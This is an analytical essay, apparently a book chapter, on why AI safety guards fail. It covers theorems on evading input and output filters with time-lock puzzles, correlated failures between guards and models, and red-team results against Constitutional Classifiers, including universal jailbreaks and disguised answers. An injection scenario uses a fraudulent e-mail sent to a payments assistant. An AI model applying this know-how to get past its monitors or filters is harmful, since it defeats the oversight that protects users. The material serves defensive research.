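Goldwasser has since worked on a more pessimistic theorem about language models. Builders usually choose a guard that uses much less compute than the main model. In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch, Goldwasser and colleagues (2025) asked what such a guard cannot do, however well it is trained.

Their main theorem concerns input filters. Suppose the main model runs for time $t$ and the filter for at most $t^{\delta}$, where $\delta$ is a fixed number between 0 and 1. If $t$ is a billion steps and $\delta$ is one half, the filter gets about 32,000. Let $G$ be a source of harmless prompts. For any sufficiently varied $G$, Ball and colleagues construct a model and a second source, $G'$, whose prompts make that model produce harmful output. For every filter $F$ within the time limit,

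$$\Big|\Pr_{z \sim G'}[F(z) = \text{block}] - \Pr_{z \sim G}[F(z) = \text{block}]\Big|$$

is close to zero. The filter therefore blocks harmful prompts from $G'$ about as often as it blocks harmless ones. If its false alarm rate is 1%, its miss rate on these prompts is about 99%, and lowering the threshold only helps by blocking harmless users equally often.

The theorem rests on the assumption that time-lock puzzles exist. These are problems that someone can set quickly but that take a long time to solve, even on many processors at once. The standard candidate is to compute

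$$r^{2^t} \bmod n,$$

where $n$ is the product of two large primes. A person who knows the primes has a shortcut. Everyone else, as far as anybody knows, has to square $r$ a total of $t$ times, and no squaring can start before the previous one ends. Whether a prompt is harmful to the constructed model depends on a calculation of this kind, which the model has time to finish and the filter does not. Cryptographers believe that no shortcut exists without the primes, but nobody has proved it.

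The theorem also requires harmless prompts to be varied, so it does not apply to a product that accepts only a short menu of fixed commands. A filter for such a product could simply compare each input with the menu.

Ball and colleagues also prove that no polynomial-time filter can separate the prompts if the model cooperates with the attacker, either by sharing a secret key or by having a public key that the attacker can use. Polynomial time means, roughly, that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the key's length, and cryptographers treat anything slower as infeasible. These results therefore cover filters more powerful than the model. They also need weaker assumptions about which computations are hard, but they require a model that someone has built to help the attacker.

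### Filters on the output

An output filter receives the answer as well as the prompt, which is enough to catch many kinds of harm. Ball and colleagues accept that such a filter is trivial to build when harmful answers are easy to recognise. Their theorem concerns harm that is hard to recognise, such as a long business plan that cuts costs by subtly recommending that the firm drop certain kinds of clients.

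To model such cases, they introduce a measure of the harm that eventually results when people act on an answer. Neither the model nor the filter can consult this measure, and computing it may require far more computation than either can perform. They then show that for any model there is a second model, about equally fast, whose answers are harmful by some such measure. No efficient filter can tell the second model's answers from the first's, even if the filter runs longer than the model. This result again assumes that time-lock puzzles exist.

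The proof uses a measure of harm chosen along with the model, so its relevance depends on whether real harms resemble that measure. Checking a record is enough to tell whether a payment went to the plumber's account. But whether a year of investment advice was bad for the client may depend on events that no filter could predict. The theorem describes a real difficulty in such cases, though an experienced adviser would recognize it without the proof.

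A filter might also rewrite a suspicious prompt instead of rejecting it. Ball and colleagues show that this fails too if a watermark (a hidden statistical mark in generated text) survives the filter's edits. No known watermark survives all edits, so this result may not apply to a filter that rephrases everything thoroughly.

| Guard | Assumption behind the theorem | Guards that it rules out |
|---|---|---|
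| Input filter | Time-lock puzzles | Filters much faster than the model |
| Input filter, where model and attacker share a secret key | One-way functions, which are easy to compute and hard to reverse | All polynomial-time filters |
| Input filter, where the model has a public key | Public-key encryption | All polynomial-time filters |
| Output filter | Time-lock puzzles, and harm that takes far more computation to judge | All efficient filters, including ones slower than the model |
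| Filter that rewrites prompts | A watermark that survives the edits | Efficient filters that make only those edits |

The conference version, *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2026), has a narrower abstract than the 2025 version. The 2025 abstract described models with "no efficient prompt filters" and concluded that an aligned system's intelligence cannot be separated from its judgment. The new abstract ties the main results to a difference in computing power between filter and model. The claim about intelligence and judgment moves to an appendix, which also contains the results about cooperating models. The central theorem hardly changed, because the earlier version already limited it to filters significantly faster than the model. But someone who read only the first abstract could easily have concluded that no filter of any size can work.

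The newer conclusion, that spending on safety should match or exceed spending on capability, still goes further than the proofs. The theorem shows that a much faster filter fails for some model. It doesn't show that every model needs a filter that uses as much computation as the model itself, or that such a filter would be good enough. A filter's running time also doesn't measure a company's total spending on safety, which also includes training and testing.

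### How far Gödel's theorem reaches

Vassilev claims a limit that doesn't depend on computing power. In a June 2026 NIST announcement, he says his proof shows that no finite set of guardrails is universally robust against adversarial prompts. The proof, published in *IEEE Security & Privacy*, builds on Kurt Gödel's 1931 discovery that any consistent set of rules strong enough for arithmetic leaves some truths unprovable. If mathematicians add one of these truths as a new rule, the expanded set still leaves another truth unprovable. Vassilev compares this to companies that patch their guardrails and then face a new attack.

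His proof uses a later version of the theorem by the mathematician Gregory Chaitin. Take a prompt $x$ from the set of forbidden prompts, and consider the statement

$$T: \text{ every program that outputs } x \text{ is longer than } n \text{ bits.}$$

There are only finitely many programs of $n$ bits or fewer and infinitely many forbidden prompts, so $T$ is true of infinitely many forbidden prompts. Suppose that, however large $n$ is, a checker could verify a proof of $T$ for some forbidden prompt. One could then write a program that goes through all forbidden prompts and all possible proofs, stops at the first proof the checker verifies, and prints the prompt. Most of this program stays the same whatever $n$ is, and writing down $n$ takes only about $\log_2 n$ bits. If the fixed part takes 10,000 bits and $n$ is a million, the program has about 10,020 bits. It would print a prompt that no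 program shorter than a million bits can print, which is a contradiction. For large enough $n$, the checker can therefore never verify $T$, even for the infinitely many prompts of which $T$ is true.

This is a familiar mathematical argument, but it doesn't establish much about guards. The truth that the checker cannot verify concerns the length of the programs that print a prompt, which a guard doesn't need to know. A guard has to decide whether the prompt is harmful, and the proof gives no reason to think this is undecidable. The program in the proof has to identify the forbidden prompts in order to go through them, so the proof assumes the ability that a guard would need. Vassilev defines the forbidden prompts as those that the policy classifies as unacceptable and blocks.

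The analogy also leaves out a difference between proving and deciding. Gödel's rules give no proof in the difficult cases, whereas a guard has to give a verdict on every input and can err in either direction. It can block whatever it cannot show to be safe. A guard that blocks everything is useless, but it is a finite rule that no prompt can defeat. It is therefore a counterexample to the general claim, and a valid theorem has to include some requirement about false alarms. Ball and colleagues include one by requiring their filter to accept harmless prompts, but Vassilev's theorem does not.

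Vassilev adds a second version for real models, which accept inputs only up to a maximum length, so the number of possible prompts is finite. A complete list of the harmful ones therefore exists mathematically, and a guard that could consult it would make no mistakes. The list is too long for anyone to compile, but that limit has nothing to do with unprovable truths.

His informal argument is more persuasive. In his example, a request to show how people break the encryption that banks use could come from a historian, a student of cryptography or a thief, and a guard that receives only that sentence can't tell which. Language has so many ambiguities of this kind that a fixed set of rules will probably miss some. His practical advice follows from this argument and doesn't depend on Gödel's theorem. He recommends that companies keep searching for new attacks and updating their guards, to make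 new attacks too expensive to find, and that they plan to limit the damage and recover quickly when an attack succeeds. He also points out that his proof gives attackers no method for finding attacks.

### What the proofs leave open

The theorem about input filters concerns a model that the proof constructs. In their notes on a lecture by Greg Gluch, who helped prove the theorem, Marinov and Fitzgerald explain that for every honest model there exists a malicious replacement that defeats the filter. It doesn't follow that a model already in use can be broken in this way. Someone has to build the replacement, for example by tampering with the training, though testing might not reveal it because it answers nearly all ordinary prompts exactly as the honest model would. Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) described the theorem less carefully,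 as applying to any filter-based system and to all future technologies.

In the 2025 version, Ball and colleagues acknowledge that their model's behaviour may be contrived, but reply that cryptographers have learned to take contrived weaknesses seriously. They cite a flaw in programs on the Ethereum blockchain that people considered a theoretical curiosity until thieves used it in 2016 to steal more than 60 million dollars. One example can't show how often such weaknesses are exploited. Better evidence that the result matters in practice is that general-purpose models will carry out many kinds of computation that a user describes, so they may need little special design to behave this way. Researchers inspired by the theorem have since got past the safeguards of several commercial chatbots by exploiting a gap between what the filter and the model could work out.

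It is also hard to tell which real guards use little enough computation for the theorem to apply. Ball and colleagues point out that most guards have far fewer parameters than the models they protect. But the theorem's limit for a guard is $t^{\delta}$ steps when the model takes $t$, and the value of $\delta$ isn't specified. If a model takes $10^{12}$ steps and its guard takes a hundredth of that, the guard still takes $10^{10}$ steps, or about $t^{0.83}$, which may or may not be below the limit. Time-lock puzzles are also hard because of the number of steps that must run in sequence, and a network with a hundredth of the parameters may have a third as many layers. The gap in sequential steps is wider when the main model writes thousands of words of reasoning before it answers and the guard reads the prompt only once.

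The theorems also don't give a miss rate for ordinary use. The 99% in the earlier example is the miss rate on prompts from $G'$, and nobody knows what share of real attacks resemble those prompts. A company that wants to know how many fraudulent e-mails its filter will miss next month has to measure it. In the conference version's experiments, two small filters let through many known jailbreaks, but most of their mistakes on unmodified prompts can be explained without cryptography.

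A product that filters both inputs and outputs is also better protected than the input theorem alone suggests. When the constructed model acts on a harmful prompt from $G'$, its answer is essentially the one the original model would have given to an undisguised request for the same thing, so an output filter that recognises the original model's answer can recognise this one too. To defeat both filters, the attacker needs harm that is also hard to recognise in the output.

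The theorems about filters apply to guards that can query the model but can't see its weights or internal activity. They don't cover a probe that reads the model's hidden states. The constructed model has to finish its slow calculation before it can act on the result, so the result must be somewhere in its internal activity, where a probe could read it without repeating the calculation. A copy of the weights would be less useful to a guard with little compute, which couldn't run them. The absence of an impossibility proof doesn't mean that probes work, however. A malicious model could store the result in a form that didn't appear in the probe's training data, and adaptive attackers continued to get past the probes that Google DeepMind tested for Gemini.

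The theorem also does not cover guards with as much computing power as the main model. Marinov and Fitzgerald give reasons not to expect much from such guards. A guard that capable could replace the untrusted model, and its builders would have to make it safe, which is as hard as making the model safe. Attackers might also defeat the guard with inputs designed specifically for it.

The suggestion to replace the model is less convincing for the payments assistant, whose main model is untrustworthy mainly because it has to read strangers' e-mail. An equally powerful guard that never reads the e-mail would be safer, but it couldn't do the main model's work, which requires reading it. How much the guard adds then depends on whether the two networks fail on the same inputs.

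### A guard without goals

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and others, proposes Scientist AI, a system meant to be powerful without being dangerous. It would estimate the probability that a statement is true or that an event will happen, and would pursue no goals of its own. One of its uses would be as a guard that checks the actions of AI agents.

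Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, describe how the check would work. For a proposed action, the system, which they call the Predictor, estimates the probability $p_a$ of a specified harm if the action goes ahead and the probability $p_0$ if it doesn't. The guard blocks the action if

$$\log\frac{p_a}{1-p_a} - \log\frac{p_0}{1-p_0} > \alpha,$$

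where $\alpha$ is a threshold that people set. If a payment would raise the probability of fraud from 0.1% to 2%, the odds of fraud become about twenty times higher and the left-hand side is about 3.

Two features of the training are meant to keep the Predictor honest. Its designers never reward it for what happens after someone uses its predictions, so training doesn't push it toward any particular outcome. They also rewrite the training data so that most texts count only as evidence that somebody made a claim. *AI Safety* (2026) gives the example of a company that says its product is safe. The data records only that the company said so, and the Predictor has to estimate whether the product is safe. In the payments assistant, an e-mail announcing the plumber's new account number would count as a claim by whoever sent it. This is a sensible way to treat a possible injection, but Bengio and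 colleagues specify only what the rewriting has to achieve and don't supply a finished algorithm.

Ball and colleagues object that their theorems limit this kind of guard too. The 2025 proposal included a Scientist AI that suggests experiments and a more powerful one that checks them for danger. By the theorem on output filters, even the more powerful one may miss some dangerous suggestions. If a Scientist AI would never behave like the malicious model in the proof, they ask why it needs a checker. When a Scientist AI guards a different and more powerful agent, the theorem on input filters applies. They note that, according to the proposal, the guard has to match the intelligence of the system it oversees. They ask why anyone would then use the untrusted agent, when the Scientist AI would have similar abilities at a similar cost.

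One possible answer to this last question is that a company may want an agent that carries out long tasks, which a system that only estimates probabilities doesn't do. This answer is weaker now that Bengio and colleagues allow people to build agents around the Predictor, with ordinary program code that calls it repeatedly and a check before each action. If these agents turn out to be as useful as others, a company would have less reason to keep an untrusted one.

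Ball and colleagues also argue that judging harm sometimes requires agency, because carrying out an action may be the only way to find out what it does. This objection applies as much to a guard with goals of its own as to Scientist AI, since that guard would also have to carry out the action, and by then the harm would have happened. If a harmless trial is possible, for instance in a simulation, ordinary software can run it and pass the results to a predictor that has no goals.

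In their 2026 safety case, Bengio and colleagues address a different worry by trying to show that training is unlikely to produce a Predictor that systematically misleads people. To cause the kind of harm they consider, the Predictor would have to underestimate danger in a coordinated way across many questions. They argue that very few of the possible networks do this and that nothing in the training selects for them. Given assumptions about how training proceeds and how rare such networks are, they prove a bound on the probability that training produces one.

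The theorems of Ball and colleagues are about a guard that fails because it cannot compute the answer, which can happen even when the guard is honest. Bengio and colleagues explicitly leave out harm from honest, uncoordinated mistakes caused by too little data or computing power. They also require that nobody has selected the training observations adversarially, and they say that a neural network's quick estimates may be brittle on unfamiliar inputs. A second component, which proposes intermediate arguments for the Predictor to evaluate, should reduce that brittleness, but nobody has yet shown how much it would help against an attacker who searches for mistakes.

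LawZero, the research organisation where Bengio and several of his co-authors work, nevertheless promotes Scientist AI as "the ideal solution" for monitoring and guarding frontier systems. The proof supports a weaker claim, that such a guard would probably not deceive its users on purpose.

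## Why a guard and the model it protects fail together

A fraudulent e-mail does harm only if the guard misses it and the main model then obeys it. Let $p_1$ be the share of such e-mails that the main model would obey on its own, and $p_2$ the guard's miss rate on the same e-mails. The share that beats both is

$$p_1p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)},$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between the two failures. It is zero if knowing that the model failed gives no information about whether the guard did, and positive if they tend to fail on the same e-mails, which is what engineers call correlated failure. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, point out that people who recommend stacking safeguards usually assume $\rho = 0$ without measuring it.

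Suppose the model and the guard each fail on 10% of attacks. If they fail independently, 1% of attacks get through. If their failures are correlated with $\rho = 0.6$, this adds $0.6 \times 0.09 = 5.4$ percentage points, and 6.4% get through. The guard is still worth having, since 10% would get through without it. But it misses 64% of the attacks that fool the model, compared with 10% of all attacks. In *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, Ghanem (2026) suggests a similar comparison for AI systems that write and check software, which divides the checker's miss rate on the writer's own flaws by its miss rate on flaws from elsewhere. A ratio of 1 means independence. The corresponding ratio here is 64% / 10% = 6.4.

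A low $\rho$ can be misleading when the two failure rates differ. If the model fails on 10% of attacks and the guard on 1%, $\rho$ cannot exceed about 0.3, even if every attack the guard misses also fools the model.

### A precedent from ordinary software

Software engineers relied on independent failures long before language models existed. In N-version programming, separate teams write versions of the same program, the versions run side by side, and the system uses the majority's output. Knight and Leveson's 1986 paper *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* tested whether such versions fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. The students were told not to discuss the work with each other, and each version had to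 pass 200 tests before it entered the experiment. The researchers then ran all 27 on a million random inputs.

Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But on 1,255 inputs at least two programs failed together, about ten times as many as their individual failure rates would produce by chance. On two inputs, eight failed at once. Some students had made the same mistake. More than one, for example, checked whether three points lie on a straight line by looking for an angle of zero, and forgot that 180 degrees also counts. Every shared fault in the preliminary analysis involved programs from both universities, so students copying from their classmates can't explain them.

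Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem may simply be harder for everyone. This alone can produce a large correlation. Suppose one attack in ten is subtle, and that the model and the guard each fail on 80% of the subtle attacks and 2.2% of the crude ones. Each then fails on 10% overall. Even if they fail independently within each group, the share that beats both is

$$0.1 \times 0.8^2 + 0.9 \times 0.022^2 \approx 6.4\%,$$

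the same as with $\rho = 0.6$. Two companies that had never shared data, code or staff could build the guard and the model and still get this result.

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents as the programmers. They used five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages, and 48 of the resulting programs passed the 200 tests. Two or more of these programs failed together on 429 of a million inputs, compared with about 115 expected by chance. Many of the faulty programs contained the same geometrical mistake, even though agents from different companies had written them in different languages.

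Redundancy still reduced failures, from an average of 387 for single programs to 131 for groups of three that voted. But one program caused more than half of all the single-program failures. Without it, the average was about 173, so much of the improvement came from outvoting one bad program. Voting didn't help when two of the three programs made the same mistake, and the worst groups still failed 419 times.

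### What the two networks share

Language models from different companies learn from much the same public text. Ghanem notes that buying the guard from another company therefore removes only some of its overlap with the main model. Ghanem cites an analysis of about 331,000 C programs written by nine models, which found that at least 62% of the programs were vulnerable and that the models made broadly the same errors. If most published examples of prompt injection are blunt commands, the guard and the main model may both learn too little about politely worded ones.

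Models also make similar errors in forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found that the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions had an average correlation of 0.77. Some correlation is unavoidable, because a surprising event makes every sensible forecast wrong in the same direction. But human forecasters face the same difficulty, and the paper gives a typical range of only 0.1 to 0.3 for them, though on different questions.

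The overlap can be larger when two models share an ancestor. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) examined the multiple-choice answers of 349 models on a leaderboard run by HuggingFace, a company that hosts open models, and of 71 models on Stanford's Helm leaderboard. For each pair of models, they counted how often both chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong.

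| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HuggingFace | 349 | 12,032 | 42.3% | 12.7% |
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33.3% |

On HuggingFace, models with the same base architecture agreed 7.6 percentage points more often, and models from the same developer 6.6 points more often. Two Llama models on Helm, which probably share most of their weights, gave the same wrong answer to 97% of the questions they both got wrong. This matters because a guard sometimes comes from the same family as the model it protects, and a buyer can't always tell. A Google model and one from the company Writer agreed on more than 99.8% of their joint errors, yet Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement that the two were related.

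Networks can also learn the same features, the cues in the input that they use to decide. An attack that disguises a cue for one network may then disguise it for the other. Probes share features with the main model most directly, because they read its hidden states. Alotaibi and Ahmed trained a probe that blocked 89 of 100 plainly worded harmful requests, then tested it on prompts that an attack had optimised against the main model alone. Of 100 such prompts, 76 succeeded without the probe and 75 with it. The attack seems to have changed the hidden states that the probe relied on, although the probe may have failed simply because it had learned from ordinary wording.

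When a guard reads the same manipulated e-mail as the main model, a plausible story about the plumber changing banks could mislead both, even if the two networks shared no training data. The attacker can also add a sentence meant only for the guard. Similarly, Ghanem points out that a human reviewer who reads a machine's verdict before forming an opinion no longer gives an independent one.

AI judges also favour models like themselves, which is a problem when the guard judges the main model's work instead of a stranger's e-mail. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) had nine models judge, without an answer key, the written answers of 39 models to exam questions. Judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, with an average correlation of 0.84. Some of the higher scores were deserved, because similar models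 were often also more accurate. After the researchers controlled for accuracy, the correlations were between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. One Qwen judge scored a small Qwen model at 71% and a larger Llama model at 67%, although the Llama model did ten percentage points better on the multiple-choice version of the questions.

This can happen without any preference for similar models, because a judge that gets a question wrong will mark the same wrong answer as correct from any model, and similar models give that answer more often. Kim and colleagues found the same effect when they used a judge's own answers as the answer key, which rules out a preference for style as the cause. Judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially those related to them. In the payments assistant, if the main model mistakes a subtotal for the amount due, a guard that reads invoices the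 same way may approve the payment.

### Better models make more similar mistakes

One might hope that these overlaps would fade as models improve. Goel and colleagues found the opposite. Their measure of similarity, CAPA, is

$$\kappa_p = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}.$$

Here $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the probability that two models pick the same option if each draws its answer from the probabilities it gives the options, and $c_{\text{exp}}$ is the same probability for independent models with the same accuracy. The score corrects for accuracy because good models agree mostly when both are right. Two independent models with 90% accuracy, for example, are both right on 81% of questions. A score of zero means that the models agree no more often than expected from their accuracy.

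They sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each with models from other developers in its group. On both question sets, more accurate models made more similar mistakes. Harder questions raised similarity only slightly, so difficulty doesn't seem to explain the trend. Kim and colleagues found the same pattern after allowing for shared developers and architectures. They also found it when 20 models rated how well job applicants suited a vacancy.

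More recent models still make correlated errors. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), AI judges chose the better of two answers. The errors of leading models from different companies had a correlation of 0.42, about the same as the 0.40 among Google's Gemini models. The average across all six leading judges was 0.44. By the standard formula for averaging correlated measurements, $n/(1+(n-1)\rho)$, six such judges are equivalent to about 1.9 independent ones.

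Larger stacks may fail together more often than these pairwise figures suggest. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) tested 15 leading models and found that all 15 were wrong on the same 3.3% of questions. A statistical model based on their average pairwise correlation had predicted 0.11%. The gap remained when the test included only one model per company.

It is less clear how much of this applies to attacks. Multiple-choice questions exaggerate similarity in some ways. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that some wrong answers are closer to the right one, so good models may choose them for similar reasons. And if the answer key is wrong, good models will agree on the right answer and the measure will count that as a shared mistake. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) partly corrects for this by using the other models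 to estimate how often wrong answers to each question coincide anyway. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, found that the largest pattern in 24 models' errors, apart from overall skill, was a preference for certain answer letters, which came mainly from one small Llama model.

More importantly, nobody chose the exam questions to make the models fail, whereas an attacker can search for inputs that make the guard and the model fail together, even if such failures are rare on ordinary inputs. Two models that share a misconception about chemistry may also differ completely in whether they obey an instruction in an e-mail. The exam results are good evidence that using a guard from a different company doesn't make its errors independent, but we can't use them to estimate $\rho$ for a product under attack.

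### Seven safeguards under attack

Alotaibi and Ahmed tried to measure the overlap under attack directly. They put seven safeguards around two open models from 2023, Vicuna-7B and Llama-2-7B, and attacked the protected models with jailbreaks for 100 harmful requests. The four learned safeguards were a guard model with 8 billion parameters, two probes, and a filter that flags text to which the main model assigns low probability. The other three were a cautionary system prompt, a vote over several slightly garbled copies of each prompt, and a simple statistic on unusual tokens.

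Their main contribution is to separate three quantities that sound alike:

- whether an attacker who may write a new prompt for each safeguard can get the same harmful requests past both;
- whether two safeguards fail on the same prompt, which is what $\rho$ in the formula describes;
- how often an attack on the complete, assembled stack succeeds.

None of these determines the others. For every request, an attacker might find one prompt that gets past a filter and another that gets past a guard, but each safeguard would have caught the prompt that got past the other.

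For the attacker who writes new prompts, a raw correlation is weak evidence of a shared weakness, because some requests are easier to get answered than others. As a baseline, Alotaibi and Ahmed therefore ran the same attack repeatedly on Vicuna with no safeguard. The successes of separate runs had an average correlation of 0.62. Among the 15 pairs of safeguards that did not include the guard model, correlations ranged from 0.49 to 0.65, which would have looked like a serious shared weakness without the baseline. Only five pairs exceeded 0.62, by at most 0.026, which was much smaller than the uncertainty, and no pair could be distinguished from the baseline. Controlling for how readily the unguarded model answered each request removed 71% of the average correlation.

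The experiment gives no reason to blame the overlap on the safeguards' designs, since an attack on the bare model produces about as much. But this doesn't show that the safeguards fail independently. The six pairs that included the guard model had correlations of 0.11 or less, which is also weak evidence of diversity. The guard model failed on 3% of requests and most other safeguards failed on about 74%. With rates that far apart, the correlation could hardly exceed 0.1, whatever the guard model had in common with the others.

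When every safeguard was tested on the same 800 prompts, two of them had a correlation of 1.000 because neither blocked anything. A probe on Llama-2 blocked 514 of the prompts, but the unguarded model would have refused almost all of those anyway. The probe missed nearly all the prompts that fooled the model.

The guard model did far better. Of the prompts optimised against Vicuna alone, 76% succeeded without the guard and 1% with it, so a guard and its model need not fail together when the attacker ignores the guard. The guard let through 3% when the attack took it into account, but 19% under a different kind of attack that used about a thirtieth of the search effort. A company that tested only the more search-intensive attack would have badly overestimated its guard.

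The safeguards performed worse together than predicted by combining their separate results. Without the guard model, the other six let through 57% of attacks on Vicuna. The prediction was 47%, and the best of the six alone let through 65%. All seven together let through about 2%, hardly better than the guard model by itself. They also refused 83% of harmless requests written to resemble harmful ones, whereas the prediction was 60% and Vicuna alone refused 8%. Some safeguards change the text that others receive, and no test of single components can capture this effect.

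Both target models are small and old, and the attacks were single-message jailbreaks rather than injections through tool results, so the numbers shouldn't be applied to a current assistant. Few attacks succeeded on Llama-2, which made its baseline too unstable to use, with estimates from 0.17 to 0.50. The method needs safeguards that fail fairly often, so it is least informative about those that rarely fail.

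### Reducing the overlap

The easiest remedy is to build the guard on a different base model, but among the strongest models this may achieve little. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* found that strong and weak judges were much more independent, with a correlation of only 0.07 between the errors of leading models and open-weight ones. A weaker guard could therefore be the better second layer. If the main model fails on 10% of attacks, 4.8% get past both models when the guard misses 10% and $\rho = 0.42$, but only 2.8% do when it misses 20% and $\rho = 0.07$. The weaker guard remains better until its miss rate reaches about 38%. However, these correlations come from judging pairs of answers, and a weak guard may be easier to attack. It may also block more legitimate invoices.

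Giving the guard different evidence, as Google does with its critic in Chrome, seems more promising against injections than changing supplier, because it deals more directly with manipulated text. A critic that can't read the invoice could still check the account number against last year's payment to the plumber, provided the main model can't edit that record. Otherwise an attacker who steers the model can change the guard's evidence too. I know of no measurement of how much this approach lowers $\rho$.

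A member that isn't learned can fail for entirely different reasons from a learned one. A program that compares account numbers with an approved list gives the same result however persuasive an e-mail is. Ghanem argues that deterministic tools can restore independence, but only for the kinds of fault they cover. Alotaibi and Ahmed's results show that avoiding learning isn't enough. Their statistic on unusual tokens blocked only 7 of the 800 shared prompts on Vicuna. On Llama-2 it blocked 295, including many that would have succeeded. The vote over garbled copies reduced successful attacks on Vicuna but not on Llama-2.

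A rule also depends on the information it uses. If a fraudster's account gets onto the approved list, the program will approve the payment, and so will any learned guard that uses the same list.

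## How learned guards perform in production

Anthropic has published error rates for two learned guards that it uses with its own models. Constitutional Classifiers screens conversations for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and auto mode decides whether the coding agent Claude Code may carry out its next action. Most of the figures come from Anthropic's own tests, so it matters who attacked the guards and which version they attacked.

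### Training a guard from written rules

In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) set out to stop universal jailbreaks, which are prompting methods that each get detailed answers to nearly every forbidden question in a field. An untrained person who wants to make a weapon needs help with many steps and can't tell a wrong answer from a right one, so an occasional leak helps them much less than a method that works reliably.

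The training data start from a "constitution", a plain-language list of permitted and restricted content. For chemical weapons, the permitted list includes explaining high-school chemistry, and the restricted list includes purifying restricted chemicals. A language model without safety training writes questions that cover the list, with harmful and harmless answers. The builders multiply these examples by translating and rephrasing them, and by rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks. Another model writes new attacks from descriptions of old ones, and contractors supply ordinary harmless queries. When a new threat appears, the builders can edit the list and generate new data without waiting to collect real attacks. The drawback is that the guard learns mostly from attacks written by a model.

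Two further-trained language models then do the guarding. The input classifier reads the whole prompt. The output classifier reads only the answer and estimates after each token $t$ the probability $p_t$ that the complete answer will be harmful. If $p_t$ crosses a threshold, the product stops the answer there. Training compares every estimate with the label $y$ of the complete answer (1 for harmful, 0 for harmless) and minimises

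$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \ell(y, p_t),$$

where $\ell$ is a standard penalty for wrong probabilities, plus a term that keeps the network good at predicting text. In use, a single high $p_t$ is enough to end the answer, because the product can't take back a decision to stop. Sharma and colleagues therefore shifted gradually during training from $p_t$ to the highest estimate so far.

The researchers first offered people up to $15,000 to attack a prototype by getting it to answer ten forbidden questions. Of 405 people invited, 183 took an active part, for an estimated 4,720 hours in total. None of their 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions with even half the detail that a model without safeguards gives. One report seemed to, but the researchers traced it to a software error that let up to 128 more tokens through after the output classifier had correctly flagged the answer.

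In a sample of the participants' prompts, about 16% succeeded against a model with no safety training. The figure is probably this low because participants had softened their questions so much to get past the guard. The main model's safety training reduced the rate only to 14%. Adding the input classifier reduced it to 2%, and using both classifiers reduced it to 0.5%.

The prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, too many for a usable product. Sharma and colleagues then built a more practical version for chemical weapons, with smaller classifiers and a longer list of permitted content. The new classifiers raised the share of automatically generated jailbreaks blocked from 14%, with the main model alone, to over 95%. In a sample of 5,000 ordinary conversations, refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations, which is too few to rule out chance.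 The increase was more noticeable for chemistry questions. The classifiers added 23.7% to the compute needed to run the model.

These results describe two different systems. People spent thousands of hours attacking the strict prototype, while the practical version faced automatically generated attacks that did not adapt to it. A public demonstration in February 2025 better showed what persistent attackers can achieve. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the post that accompanied the research, reports that 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours trying to get answers to eight questions about chemical weapons. Nobody succeeded in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two, one of them with a universal jailbreak.

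Anthropic points out that the participants had advantages. They received an automatic grade for each attempt, whereas a real attacker would have to test the answers by following them. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, although in a real product it could investigate accounts that repeatedly trigger them. Both points are fair, but no one breached the classifiers in the first five days, so a five-day demonstration would have found no breach.

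### Cheap checks before expensive ones

The original design used separate classifiers for the question and the answer, so an attacker could have the model disguise its answer to look harmless to anyone who hadn't read the question. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) closed much of this gap with an exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the question while the model is still writing. Disguises also make the model's answers less accurate, and so less useful to the attacker. Two that the researchers tested reduced Claude Opus 4's score on difficult science questions from 74% to 49% and 32%.

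The exchange classifier cost half as much again to run as the original pair. To save money, Cunningham and colleagues put a smaller classifier in front of it, which reads everything and passes on only what looks suspicious. The small classifier can raise many false alarms, because each one leads to a second look and not to a refusal. It cost about a third as much as the large one and passed on about a tenth of the traffic. Relative to running the large classifier on everything, the pair therefore cost

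$$\tfrac{1}{3} + \tfrac{1}{10} \approx 0.43,$$

and about three quarters of that went on the first stage. Any large further saving had to come from there. A first stage also limits how good the whole chain can be, since the second stage never gets to read what the first one lets pass.

The final version uses a linear probe as its first stage. It works like the simple probe described earlier, but it uses all layers and gives a running verdict. Write $x_t$ for the hidden states of token $t$ at every layer. During training the probe averages its scores over 16 tokens,

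$$\bar z_t = \frac{1}{16}\sum_{k=0}^{15}\big(w^\top x_{t-k} + b\big),$$

so that one odd token can't stop an answer. It then minimises

$$\sum_t \omega_t\,\ell\big(y, \sigma(\bar z_t)\big), \qquad \omega_t = \frac{e^{\bar z_t}}{\sum_s e^{\bar z_s}}.$$

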